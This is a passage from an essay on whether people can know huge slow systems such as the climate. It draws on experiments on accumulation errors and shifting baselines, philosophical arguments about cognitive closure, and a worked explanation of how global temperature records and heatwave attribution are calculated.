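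*Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (Sterman, 2011) reports that people make the same mistake with an ordinary bathtub, so the size of the atmosphere isn't the cause. *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) describes a test using a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of half an hour. Nearly everyone could say when the most people came in, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. It was fullest when the number leaving overtook the number entering.

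Nor is it a problem of capacity, since a person has to compare only two numbers to know whether a bath is filling.

### Does a better format help?

Cronin and colleagues tried the store problem with different displays and settings, and people kept getting it wrong. The researchers concluded that the trouble was not an inability to read graphs. In *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, Helen Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) gave 148 people a standard problem of this kind. People made fewer mistakes when the format drew attention to the overall structure instead of the separate points, and also when they had just done a visual task that made them look at a whole shape instead of its details.

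These findings are less contradictory than they look. People given a table instead of a line graph still see each minute separately, whereas Fischer and Gonzalez changed what people attended to. Their change reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them, and a single session cannot show whether people would remember the lesson when they next read about emissions.

Sterman thinks more information will not be enough and recommends letting people try simulations themselves. According to MIT News, his group has built climate simulators for policymakers, business leaders and journalists. A user can cut emissions, see carbon dioxide levels keep rising, and try again. Most people learned how baths work through similar trial and error, though the experiments suggest they learned less than one would expect.

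### Five years to normal

The people in the experiments described so far had all the information in front of them. With slow changes, people also have to remember what things used to be like.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts written by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared this with the local temperature and its history since 1981. People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but after about five years of the same unusual temperatures, they stopped commenting. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather between two and eight years earlier.

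Suppose a town warms by 0.04 degrees every year. After a century it is 4 degrees warmer. But if the people there compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before, each year is only 0.2 degrees warmer than what they consider normal. Moore and colleagues did a more realistic version with 40 runs of a climate model that assumed very high emissions. On average, 26 per cent of years felt cooler than expected, even as the country became much hotter.

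People might stop mentioning the heat because they have learned to cope with it. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Very hot, humid weeks and very cold ones made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of similar temperatures, so people still felt worse after they had stopped remarking on the weather. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* adds that research on suicides and emergency department visits also suggests that people are not adapting.

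The main doubt is that posts may not reflect what people notice. Someone may know that summers have become hotter but see no point in saying so again. The results for hot weather are also less precise than those for cold. Moore and colleagues looked only at average temperatures, and people may take longer to get used to floods and wildfires.

### The lake that stopped freezing

As an undergraduate at Princeton University, Grace Liu talked to residents and searched old newspapers, and found that skating on Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, had declined sharply over the past century. Her finding led to the experiments that Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey report in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

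In the main experiment, some people saw a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers gave both sets of data equally strong trends. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. A second experiment gave similar results with data from real lakes. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that 235 people took part in it.

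Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). A randomly chosen person who had seen the lake chart would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61 per cent of the time. That is a useful effect for such a small change, but the two groups' ratings still overlapped a great deal.

It is less clear that the lake chart helped people understand the climate. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a further experiment in which about 400 people were asked whether they saw a sudden shift in the data. Those shown yes-or-no charts were more likely to see one, and they agreed more about when it had happened. But the underlying change was gradual, so the researchers call the shift an "illusion". A yes-or-no chart also hides how close each winter came to freezing the lake. The chart seems to correct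 the belief that little is changing by encouraging a smaller mistake, the belief that the change is sudden.

Unlike the question about where a million belongs on a line, the question about impact has no exact right answer. The experiment shows that the display affects how serious a trend looks, but someone who already took the temperature graph seriously enough would not have needed the lake display.

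### How does a zip work?

People also overestimate how much they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood things like a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked and answered harder questions, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. They rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it.

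The first of the twelve studies used only sixteen graduate students at Yale, but the later ones found the same effect in other groups. To rule out the possibility that any difficult test makes people more modest, Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking cookies, and the plots of films. Confidence fell much less for these, so people seem to be better at judging whether they can name a country's capital than whether they can explain how a lock works.

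The illusion was strongest for devices with visible working parts, perhaps because people mistake what they could find out by looking for what they already know. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion with natural phenomena, and other researchers have found it with policies, so people may overestimate their understanding of the climate too, even though most of its workings are out of sight.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that after people tried to explain policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, they became less sure they understood them and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the work with 1,054 people in three studies. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions were as extreme as before.

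### What does size change?

The firmest limit in these experiments is on how many relations a person can combine at once, and it does not depend on the size of the thing being considered. People can reach it as quickly with a question about cakes as with one about the atmosphere, though they will reach it more often when thinking about the climate, which has more interacting parts than a cake shop. Practice can help them form better chunks, and they can write down what they can't hold in memory, but no study here found a way for anyone to relate many more variables in a single act of thought.

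Size matters when people place numbers on a line, as some adults who do well up to a thousand make mistakes with millions. But teaching reduces this error, and about half of Landy's participants did not make it. People make the bathtub mistake even with something as small as a bath, and they make it less often when they attend to the whole pattern.

Slow change is harder to classify. Whether people notice it depends on how long the change takes compared with how far back they look when they decide what is normal, so the problem can affect anything that changes slowly, whatever its size. Parents who see a child every day may not notice how much the child has grown until a grandparent visits. They can track the growth without a better memory by marking the child's height on a door frame.

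## Is what cannot be pictured also closed to knowledge?

The academics who couldn't relate five variables in their heads could have found the answer with a pencil and 31 subtractions. Some philosophers think there are truths we could not reach even with written calculation, because human minds cannot form the concepts or theories those truths require. If so, people who cannot picture the whole of a hyperobject may also be unable to know important truths about it. But the best-known argument for such a limit is about consciousness and has almost nothing to do with size.

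### Thoughts nobody can think

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argues that every mind has some built-in structure, which restricts the concepts it can form. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his conclusion that there are "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The argument applies to any finite mind, however clever, even one that can think infinitely many thoughts. For example, someone who could think only of even numbers would have infinitely many to think of but could never think of seven.

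Computers have limits of this sort too. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So Fodor is probably right that we have some limits. But his argument doesn't identify any subject that lies beyond them or give any reason to think that large things are more likely to be out of reach than small ones.

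Thomas Nagel reaches a similar conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could never understand some truths, including much of mathematics, but these would still be true if nobody else existed. Beings as far above us as we are above these people might likewise understand things that we never will.

Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel only explains why most people find that view implausible and doesn't answer the reasons philosophers have given for it. The criticism is fair, but anyone who holds the view still has to explain why our abilities would be enough when the nine-year-olds' are not.

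Nagel's most famous example of something we can't conceive of is the experience of a bat. As a review in The New York Review of Books explains, we could know all about the brain mechanisms behind a bat's sonar without having any idea what its sonar experiences are like. A common pipistrelle weighs about five grams, so vast size doesn't explain why we can't conceive of its experiences.

### McGinn's argument

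Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), goes further than Fodor and names a subject he thinks is closed to us. He says that a mind has "cognitive closure" with respect to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It could notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, but it could never have the concept of a molecule, so the connection would always puzzle it even though nothing about the gas is mysterious.

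McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces conscious experience.
2. We could form a concept of this property only by examining our own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining our experience doesn't reveal the property, because nobody can tell by introspection how a pain depends on the brain.
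4. Observing the brain doesn't reveal it either. The senses present things in space, and no arrangement of things in space would make it intelligible that experience arises from them.
5. We can't infer the property from what we observe in the brain, because physical observations never require more than physical concepts to explain them.
6. We can therefore never form a concept of the property.

Very little of this carries over to big things. McGinn accepts that we can form concepts of things we can't perceive, and suggests that we form the concept of a molecule by thinking of objects like those we see, only smaller. The same method works for large things, since an ocean current is rather like a stream, only bigger. The climate and the biosphere are also spread out in space, and McGinn thinks our minds are good at understanding matter in space.

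He also says that the property he has in mind is not "too distant or too small or too large or too complex" for us. It may even be quite simple. Our descendants could have much bigger brains and still not understand it if they formed their concepts as we do.

### Using a theory without grasping it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understanding": having a theory that represents something correctly, and finding a theory intuitive. They use "psychological closure" for cases where people could never find a true theory intuitive, and argue that people might still discover, state and test such a theory. The table shows the four situations they distinguish.

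| Can people have the true theory? | Would it make intuitive sense to them? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics |
| No | No | Consciousness, as Vlerick and Boudry interpret McGinn |
| No | A false theory does instead | The view that the mind is not physical, if McGinn is right |

Quantum mechanics is strange even in simple experiments. Physicists can send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron lands at one spot on a screen behind the barrier, but after many thousands have landed, the spots form stripes, with gaps where there are hardly any.

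To predict the stripes, physicists assign each route an electron could take an "amplitude", a number that can be positive or negative (or complex, which makes no difference here). They add the amplitudes for the two routes and square the total to get a probability. Suppose the amplitude for reaching a certain spot through either slit is 0.1 in size. With one slit open, the probability of an electron landing there is 0.1², or 0.01. With both open, the probability is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04 if the amplitudes have the same sign and (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 if they have opposite signs, rather than the 0.02 that common sense suggests. Opening a second slit can therefore stop electrons from reaching a place they reached before.

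Anyone can do this calculation, but it's very hard to imagine what an electron would have to be like to behave this way. The version of quantum mechanics that covers electrons and light nevertheless predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in a trillion. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped develop that version, said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics."

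Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a theory can be true without making intuitive sense. Ptolemy's astronomy made intuitive sense for more than a thousand years, but it was false.

Quantum mechanics may not be the best example for their purpose. Physicists still disagree about what happens between the slits and the screen, and Boudry and colleagues say that physicists don't even try to agree on a "true" picture of a quantum state. Physicists can also get the same predictions without amplitudes, by using a function that resembles a probability but sometimes has negative values. Someone on McGinn's side could therefore say that quantum mechanics predicts superbly but that nobody knows what it represents. If so, physicists may lack some actual understanding of quantum mechanics, as well as the feeling of understanding it.

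The tesseract, a four-dimensional cube that Boudry and colleagues also discuss, avoids this problem because mathematicians agree on what it is. If we drag a square at right angles to itself, we get a cube, and if we could drag a cube in a fourth direction, we would get a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners, so the tesseract has 16, with 8 where the cube starts and 8 where it stops. The cube's 12 edges also appear at both ends, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge on the way, so the tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. We can prove this even though we can't picture a tesseract.

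The climate, like the tesseract, can be known even though it cannot be pictured. Scientists disagree about how much warming to expect, but they know what a temperature record describes.

### What McGinn could say in reply

Vlerick and Boudry take much of their evidence from McGinn's later book *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), where he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". They are right that such confusion is poor evidence that no one will ever find the true theory. But in his 1989 article, McGinn treats our bafflement only as a reason to look for a limit, then argues separately that none of our ways of forming concepts could lead to the property that explains consciousness. He says that if God revealed this property to us, the mystery would disappear.

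McGinn is claiming, then, that we could never get the true theory of consciousness, not that we could have it and be unable to make sense of it. Physicists developed quantum mechanics because older theories couldn't explain their measurements, whereas McGinn thinks no measurement of the brain will ever lead anyone towards the concept we need. This seems to be his best answer, and Vlerick and Boudry's distinction doesn't refute it.

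But it depends on steps 2 and 5 of his argument, which look weak. Researchers can examine experience and study the brain together. An anaesthetist, for example, can gradually change a patient's dose while asking what the patient feels and recording brain activity. A theory would then have to explain how the reports relate to the recordings, and McGinn hasn't shown that nobody could come up with the right concept for this. Some new concepts, such as that of an amplitude, also aren't based on smaller or larger versions of things we can see.

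Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that our minds may be closed to some things even if McGinn's argument fails. They also distinguish cognitive closure from limits that have nothing to do with our minds, such as the edge of the visible universe.

### Notebooks for dogs

Vlerick and Boudry, in their paper with Edis, add that McGinn and others who share his view tend to consider a single, unaided brain. We can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments can convert it into something we can see. Writing, mathematics and discussion with other people extend our thinking in a similar way. Scientists can model the climate with equations and computers, which none of them could do with a bare brain.

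Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although our brains have changed little since then. Boudry and colleagues think that anyone who declares a subject closed has to show that no possible combination of tools would help. They expect that if we do reach the limits of knowledge, it will feel less like hitting a wall than like wading into a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last.

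This history is encouraging but one-sided evidence, because a list of problems people have solved can't include any they are incapable of solving. The list would look much the same whether or not such problems existed. McGinn could also point out that tools help only those who have the concepts to use them, so a notebook wouldn't help a dog learn physics.

But the dog's situation is very different from ours with the climate. We already have the concepts of temperature, pressure and heat, and we know what kinds of observations would help us measure them more accurately. The notebook is useful to us because what we lack is mostly memory and time.

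### Checkmate in four

Donald Davidson raised a more basic doubt about closure, questioning whether it makes sense to talk about truths wholly beyond our concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) considers the popular idea that different groups organise their experience with different systems of concepts. He argues that a system completely different from ours would have to consist of beliefs that were "largely true but not translatable" into our language.

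Davidson thinks we have no idea of truth in another language that is independent of translation. For example, when we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, we are translating it. If we could never translate any of a group's sentences, Davidson would say we had no grounds for calling them true, or even for regarding them as sentences.

Davidson's argument may be a good reason to be suspicious of wholly alien concepts, but it is less convincing about what humans can understand. English in 1700 had no word for an electron, so nobody could have translated a modern physics textbook into it without extending the language. Davidson's claim is more plausible if he allows English to be extended, but then showing that English could express something doesn't show that any English speaker could follow it.

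Edward illustrates this difference with a child who knows the rules of chess and is watching a game when one player resigns. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and both players try to explain how, but the child can't follow them. Tests show that the child will never understand such explanations except in simple cases, despite having all the necessary concepts, such as a king and a move. Edward suggests that much cleverer beings could likewise make true statements that we could translate into our language but never understand. So Davidson could accept that some truths are beyond us.

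Unlike McGinn's limit, this one can depend on how big or complicated something is. If the losing player has ten possible replies at each of three turns, the winner's explanation has to cover 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines of play. McGinn briefly mentions a similar limit when he says we couldn't grasp a theory that exceeded the finite capacity of our minds.

But with enough patience, the child could still confirm that the players are right by playing through the 1,000 lines one at a time and checking that each ends in checkmate. The child would then know that the win was forced, but still not understand the explanation as a whole. The same is true of chess players with some endgames. Computers have worked out the best play for positions with up to seven pieces, and in one of these the quickest forced checkmate takes 549 moves. Even grandmasters can make little sense of most of the moves, but they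 don't doubt the result.

The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American, suspects that we may first reach the limits of what we can grasp with very complex systems such as our own brains. He may be right about intuitive understanding. But if complexity is the only difficulty, we should expect to lose our intuitive sense of a system well before we lose the ability to check particular claims about it.

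### Maps and bombs

Some critics of modern society distinguish knowing from picturing in much the same way. In *Postmodernism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism* (1991), Fredric Jameson argues that people can no longer picture the global economic system or their own place in it. But he insists that he has called the system only "unrepresentable", never unknowable, and he credits the economist Ernest Mandel with a rich account of how it works.

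Jameson's best-known example of this kind of disorientation is the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles, which has four identical towers around a lobby where visitors couldn't get their bearings. The shops on its balconies suffered because customers who had found one were unlikely to find it again. The hotel eventually added colour coding and signs, so that a customer could get to the right shop without picturing the whole building.

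Jameson also notes that no flat map of the round Earth can be fully accurate. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger. But the distortion follows a rule, and anyone who knows it can work out the true area from the map. At 60 degrees north, for example, distances appear twice as long as they would at the equator, so areas appear four times as large. The Earth's size doesn't cause the distortion, since nobody can flatten an orange peel without tearing or stretching it either.

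Jameson wanted people to have better mental maps of the economy mainly so they could act politically. He took the idea from Kevin Lynch's research on how residents picture their cities. Someone with no mental map of a city can follow directions to work, but won't know what to do if a road is closed. This is partly a failure of understanding, since they can't answer a question the directions didn't cover. But they could answer it with a paper map, so they don't need the picture in their head.

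In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), Günther Anders argues that people can make things whose effects they can't imagine. He thought that our powers of making and thinking could grow almost indefinitely, our imagination much less, and our feelings hardly at all. He wrote that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but can't mourn them. He recommended exercises to stretch the imagination, hoping that people would come to feel responsible for what they were doing.

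Anders allows that thinking can keep up with making, so he doesn't show that the engineers who built the bomb had to imagine its effects to know them. Someone who knows only the number of deaths still seems not to really understand what happened. But they could learn much of what they are missing from one survivor's account of one street, without picturing a hundred thousand deaths at once. It isn't clear what further facts they would learn if they could picture them all.

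The way people learn quantum mechanics is better evidence that intuition helps with understanding. Boudry and colleagues say that beginners have to trust the mathematics, whereas experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. They also often know roughly what answer to expect before calculating it in detail. Experts develop this sense partly by comparing electrons with things they can picture, such as ordinary waves, although none of these comparisons is exact.

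Leibniz warned that a contradiction can go unnoticed when we think in symbols, and a rough picture is one way to catch it. But people can still reason incorrectly when they have a picture. Many make the bathtub mistake even though nearly everyone has watched a bath fill.

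## How can people know a system that no one can hold in mind?

Nobody has watched the average temperature of the Earth rise. No thermometer shows it, and nobody could hold in mind all the readings used to calculate it. Zhang and Zhu (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that it was 14.53°C in November 2026, about 2.05 degrees above the average for Novembers between 1850 and 1900, based on preliminary data from the European Union's climate service, Copernicus. According to The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), no earlier month on record had exceeded pre-industrial levels by more than 2 degrees.

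### Three thermometers

NOAA NCEI, a US government data centre, collects monthly temperatures from about 26,000 weather stations, and its oldest readings date from the eighteenth century. Three imaginary stations can show how researchers turn such records into one number. Valley and Peak are close together at 60 degrees north, and Island is on the equator.

Researchers first look for changes in the readings that the weather didn't cause. Nearly every station replaces or moves its thermometer at some point. Suppose that in 2005 the staff at Valley move theirs from a sunny wall to a shaded garden, and the readings drop by 0.8 degrees. Nobody could tell this drop from a real cooling using Valley's record alone.

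*Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes a program that finds artificial shifts in temperature records by comparing stations in pairs. Suppose a station called Valley was on average 9 degrees warmer in July than one called Peak before 2005, but only 8.2 degrees warmer afterwards. The change could have happened at either station. But if Valley also dropped by 0.8 degrees relative to its other neighbours, while the differences between Peak and those neighbours stayed the same, the change almost certainly happened at Valley. The researchers can then add 0.8 degrees to Valley's later readings.

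Next, they subtract each station's own average for the same month over a fixed baseline period. They call the result an "anomaly".

| Station | Average July in the baseline period | This July, as read | Correction | Anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valley | 15.0°C | 16.0°C | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Peak | 6.0°C | 8.0°C | none | +2.0 |
| Island | 27.0°C | 27.7°C | none | +0.7 |

Anomalies make it less important which stations are open. If Peak closed and researchers averaged raw temperatures, the average for the two northern stations would go from a baseline of 10.5 degrees to Valley's 16.8, which would look like 6.3 degrees of warming. The average anomaly would change only from 1.9 to 1.8 degrees. According to RealClimate, a climate science blog, subtracting the baseline also cancels any error that stays the same over time, such as a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high.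 Anomalies also tend to be similar over hundreds of kilometres, so one station can represent places that have none.

The third step is to divide the globe into cells and average the anomalies in each. Valley and Peak share a cell, with an average of 1.9 degrees, and Island has a cell to itself, with 0.7. Finally, researchers weight each cell by its area. If every cell covers five degrees of latitude and five of longitude, as in NOAA NCEI's *Background Information*, a cell centred at 60 degrees north has half the area of one on the equator, because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. The average for this small world is therefore

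(1 × 1.9 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 1.1 degrees.

A simple average of the three stations would have given 1.5 degrees, because two of the three thermometers are in the smaller cell. If nobody had corrected Valley's readings, the answer would have been about 0.97.

NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis* makes different choices. It divides the Earth's surface into 8,000 cells of equal area, each about the size of Latvia. Any station within 1,200 kilometres of a cell's centre contributes to it, and its weight falls steadily with distance, so a station 300 kilometres away counts three times as much as one 900 kilometres away. NASA's researchers identify urban stations by how bright their surroundings look to satellites at night, and adjust their trends to match those of rural stations nearby. They take sea temperatures from another dataset, and give the two hemispheres equal weight.

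Over the whole globe since the late nineteenth century, these corrections make the measured warming slightly smaller, although they lead some people to suspect that researchers manufactured it. They reduce it mainly because sailors used to haul up seawater in buckets, and the water cooled on deck before anyone measured it. The early readings were therefore too low, and raising them makes the rise since then smaller.

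### A past that keeps changing

In *A Vast Machine*, the historian Paul Edwards (2010) describes how people came to have thermometer readings from most of the planet. People took sporadic instrument readings from the seventeenth century and systematic ones from the 1850s. Nineteenth-century weather services exchanged reports, but their forecasters worked mainly on single regions because processing the whole world's figures by hand would have taken far too long. The first computer forecasts, in the mid-1950s, needed much more data. This need, Cold War politics and the promise of satellites led in the 1960s to the World Weather Watch, which joined national systems into one network.

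Climate researchers had to care whether someone had moved a thermometer thirty years earlier, which mattered little to forecasters interested in the next few days. From the 1970s, climate researchers went back through the history of the observing system, sometimes one measurement at a time. Paul Edwards calls this "infrastructural inversion", and it can reveal moved stations, misapplied standards or even faked logbooks.

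Researchers keep finding old records and improving their methods, so the known history of the climate keeps changing slightly. Paul Edwards calls this "shimmering". Edwards (2011) says there will "never be a single, perfect, definitive global data set", and that people who want to stir up controversy can misrepresent this as a lack of knowledge. A complete record of the climate is therefore rather like one of Kant's regulative ideas, since researchers keep working towards it without expecting to have it.

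The disagreements are usually small. Chan (2024) reports that NOAA's land temperatures for 1880 to 1940 are on average 0.02 degrees cooler than one other group's and 0.14 degrees cooler than another's. One possible reason is that the groups detect and correct changes like the one at Valley in different ways.

When two years are nearly tied, small differences between datasets can change which one ranks as warmer. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) compared six global datasets in early November. The chance that 2026 would beat 2024 as the warmest year was 97 per cent in one dataset and under 20 per cent in another. But in all six, the first nine months of the year were the second warmest on record. Someone who knows only that scientists can't agree whether 2026 was the hottest year could easily conclude that they can't agree whether the world is warming.

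Paul Edwards's best-known claim is that "without models, there are no data". He says nobody can turn scattered observations, even those from satellites, into a global record without models. Copernicus, for example, produces its temperature record by "reanalysis", in which a weather-forecasting model estimates conditions throughout the atmosphere and observations keep those estimates close to what happened.

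This is a useful reply to people who say they will believe in global warming when they see data instead of models. But Paul Edwards uses "model" very broadly. The calculation for Valley, Peak and Island uses a model in his sense, because it assumes that temperatures at neighbouring stations should rise and fall together and that one station can represent a whole cell, but it doesn't simulate the atmosphere. A person could therefore distrust every forecast for 2100 and still have good reason to accept the temperature record for the twentieth century.

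### Five times as likely

A global average cannot show whether warming influenced a particular heatwave. In early January 2026, temperatures in Melbourne and Sydney passed 40°C during south-eastern Australia's most severe heatwave in six years. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) examines the heatwave's three hottest days.

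Such studies compare p₁, the chance in any one year of heat at least this extreme in today's climate, with p₀, the chance in a climate without human-caused warming. The "risk ratio" is p₁ divided by p₀. According to 21st Century Weather's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely* (2026), Australians can now expect heat like this about once every 5 years, instead of once every 25. So p₁ is 0.20, p₀ is 0.04, and the risk ratio is 5.

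No one can observe what the climate would be like without warming, so the researchers have to estimate p₀. They use weather records to see how extremes have changed as the world has warmed, and climate models to simulate a cooler world. They also estimated that warming made these three days about 1.6 degrees hotter.

The two results describe the same shift. Suppose that the temperature of the hottest three days varies from year to year along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees. (The researchers use other curves, which suit extremes better.) A temperature reached in one year out of five is then about 1.5 degrees above the average for such days. If every year were 1.6 degrees cooler, that same temperature would be 3.1 degrees above average, and the chance of reaching it in a given year would be about one in 24. So a fairly small change in temperature can greatly change how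 often people experience extreme heat.

A risk ratio of 5 means that out of 20 such heatwaves in a century of today's climate, about 4 would have reached the same temperature without warming. It doesn't mean that warming caused four fifths of any one heatwave. Nobody can tell which 16 needed warming to get that hot, but warming probably made all 20 hotter. Morton makes the same point less precisely by calling an event a local manifestation of global warming.

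The figure of 5 is also uncertain. The climate models showed a smaller change than the weather records did, and World Weather Attribution says that 5 is likely to be an underestimate. A weak La Niña, which is a natural variation, had the opposite effect to climate change, making such heat roughly 20 to 45 per cent less likely and 0.3 to 0.5 degrees cooler.

Researchers' findings about how climate change affects a heatwave depend on what they compare. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) compares the European heatwave of June 2026 with earlier years rather than with a world without warming. It finds that daytime heat like this would have been about ten times less likely in 2003 and virtually impossible in June 1976. LSCE's *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* instead compares days from 1950–1987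 with days from 1988–2025 that had similar winds and pressures. This method shows how much hotter a given weather pattern has become, but not whether warming has made the pattern more common.

The method can also fail to find an effect. Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025, hitting poorest hardest* (2025) reports that World Weather Attribution studied 22 events from that year in depth and found that climate change had made 17 of them more severe or more likely.

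### Does software see the climate?

In *Hyperobjects*, Morton says that very powerful processors now map the climate in phase space, the abstract space of a system's possible states. "Software 'sees' them for us," Morton writes of hyperobjects, and we then see data or slices. Morton made a similar point earlier, in *rutgers talk hyperobjects are phased* (2011), saying that software can see things that people see only "in pieces and shadows".

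People end up looking at slices of the climate, but it doesn't follow that their software sees the whole. The program that corrects Valley's readings subtracts one list of numbers from another, which a clerk could do with a pencil without having the whole climate in mind. A larger program handles more numbers, but it still works through them one operation after another.

Morton also says that graphics of attractors are the scientific work itself, not just a visual aid. That may be true of the Lorenz attractor, whose shape was a large part of the discovery. But people do nearly all the work on the temperature record before they graph it.

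McKenzie Wark, who complained that Morton skips the work of producing knowledge, describes in Public Seminar how that work disappears from view in three steps. First, people and instruments produce knowledge of something like climate change. Then someone generalises from it to a metaphor, such as the hyperobject. Finally, the metaphor's dependence on the earlier work is forgotten, and the hyperobject seems to have come first. Morton's use of Husserl's coin is a small example. Morton is interested in the side we can't see, but Wark thinks we should attend to "the labor of the flipping".

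Wark seems right that the science came before the concept of hyperobjects. In Morton's book, news of hyperobjects arrives like "information from aliens", and Wark replies that it came from the natural sciences. Wark adds that one needs climate science to understand hyperobjects, but not the other way round. A commenter objects that NASA's computers supplied only data, and that it took a literary thinker to come up with the concept. But meteorologists were already treating the atmosphere as one global system when they planned the World Weather Watch, half a century before Morton's book.

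Wark is less convincing about Morton's statement that global warming "is not a function of our measuring devices", which Wark "simply cannot accept". Wark argues that researchers first confirm a theory with instruments and models, and only then use it to describe how things were before they looked. But this is an account of how people learn about warming, and Morton's statement is about the warming itself. The air at Valley warmed by 1.8 degrees whichever wall the thermometer was on, and the researchers corrected the readings because they wanted a figure that didn't depend on the wall.

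### Who knows that the world has warmed?

No one has checked every reading, correction and line of code behind the global average. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked what relying on other people's work in this way means for knowledge. His main example came from William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee who had worked on an experiment to measure how often a certain kind of particle appears. The team searched about 2.5 million photographs to find 47 useful events, and the resulting paper had 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and some could not have explained how others had done their parts.

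Hardwig thought this left two options. Either each physicist knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it although no single member does. He found the second easier to accept because it keeps the traditional idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it.

The second option can't be right if it means only that the evidence exists somewhere in the community. Suppose one person knows how fast water is running into a bath and another knows how fast it is draining, but they never speak. Together they have all the evidence that the bath will overflow, yet it would be odd to say that anybody, even the pair of them, knows it will. Somebody has to combine the two numbers, and that person then knows the bath will overflow, even if they took both numbers on trust.

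The first option therefore seems better, at least when people have good reasons for their trust. NASA's researchers used to do more of the quality control on station records themselves, but now leave most of it to NOAA. NOAA's programs look for problems such as the same value repeated for five months in a row, or one station's figures copied into another's. A NASA researcher who relies on these checks hasn't repeated them, but could find out what they are and test a sample.

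Outsiders can check the work too. In 2007, programmers from a project called Clear Climate Code began rewriting NASA's whole analysis in a different form, which anyone can now download. If a programming mistake at NASA had produced the warming in its results, the new version should have exposed it. Paul Edwards says that volunteers have also surveyed weather stations for sources of error, and that mainstream scientists take up the most significant results.

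Most people will never do any of this and have to judge whom to trust. Hardwig thought this was often rational, since untrained people who insist on working everything out alone will usually do worse. But people who can't assess the evidence may also be poor at choosing between experts. They can at least ask whether several groups got similar results, and whether the groups could have made the same mistake. For example, six global temperature datasets are not fully independent, because several of them use readings from many of the same thermometers.

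### Too many steps to follow

Other people can hold evidence that one person lacks, but for some calculations nobody holds all of it. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004) and later work, Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know every step that matters to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no human could ever know them all.

Climate simulations are a good example. A simulation that divides the atmosphere into about 2.5 million boxes and calculates their state every half-hour needs about 1.75 million time steps to cover a century, or more than four trillion box updates. A person who checked one update every second, without sleeping, would need about 140,000 years, longer than the longest period that Morton calls petrifying.

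A physicist can understand the rules that each update follows, but there are too many updates for a person to work through. This differs from psychological closure, in which people can't make intuitive sense of a theory they can state and test. The limit here depends on how quickly a person can work and how long they live, and it can apply to very small things, since simulating how a single protein folds may also take trillions of steps.

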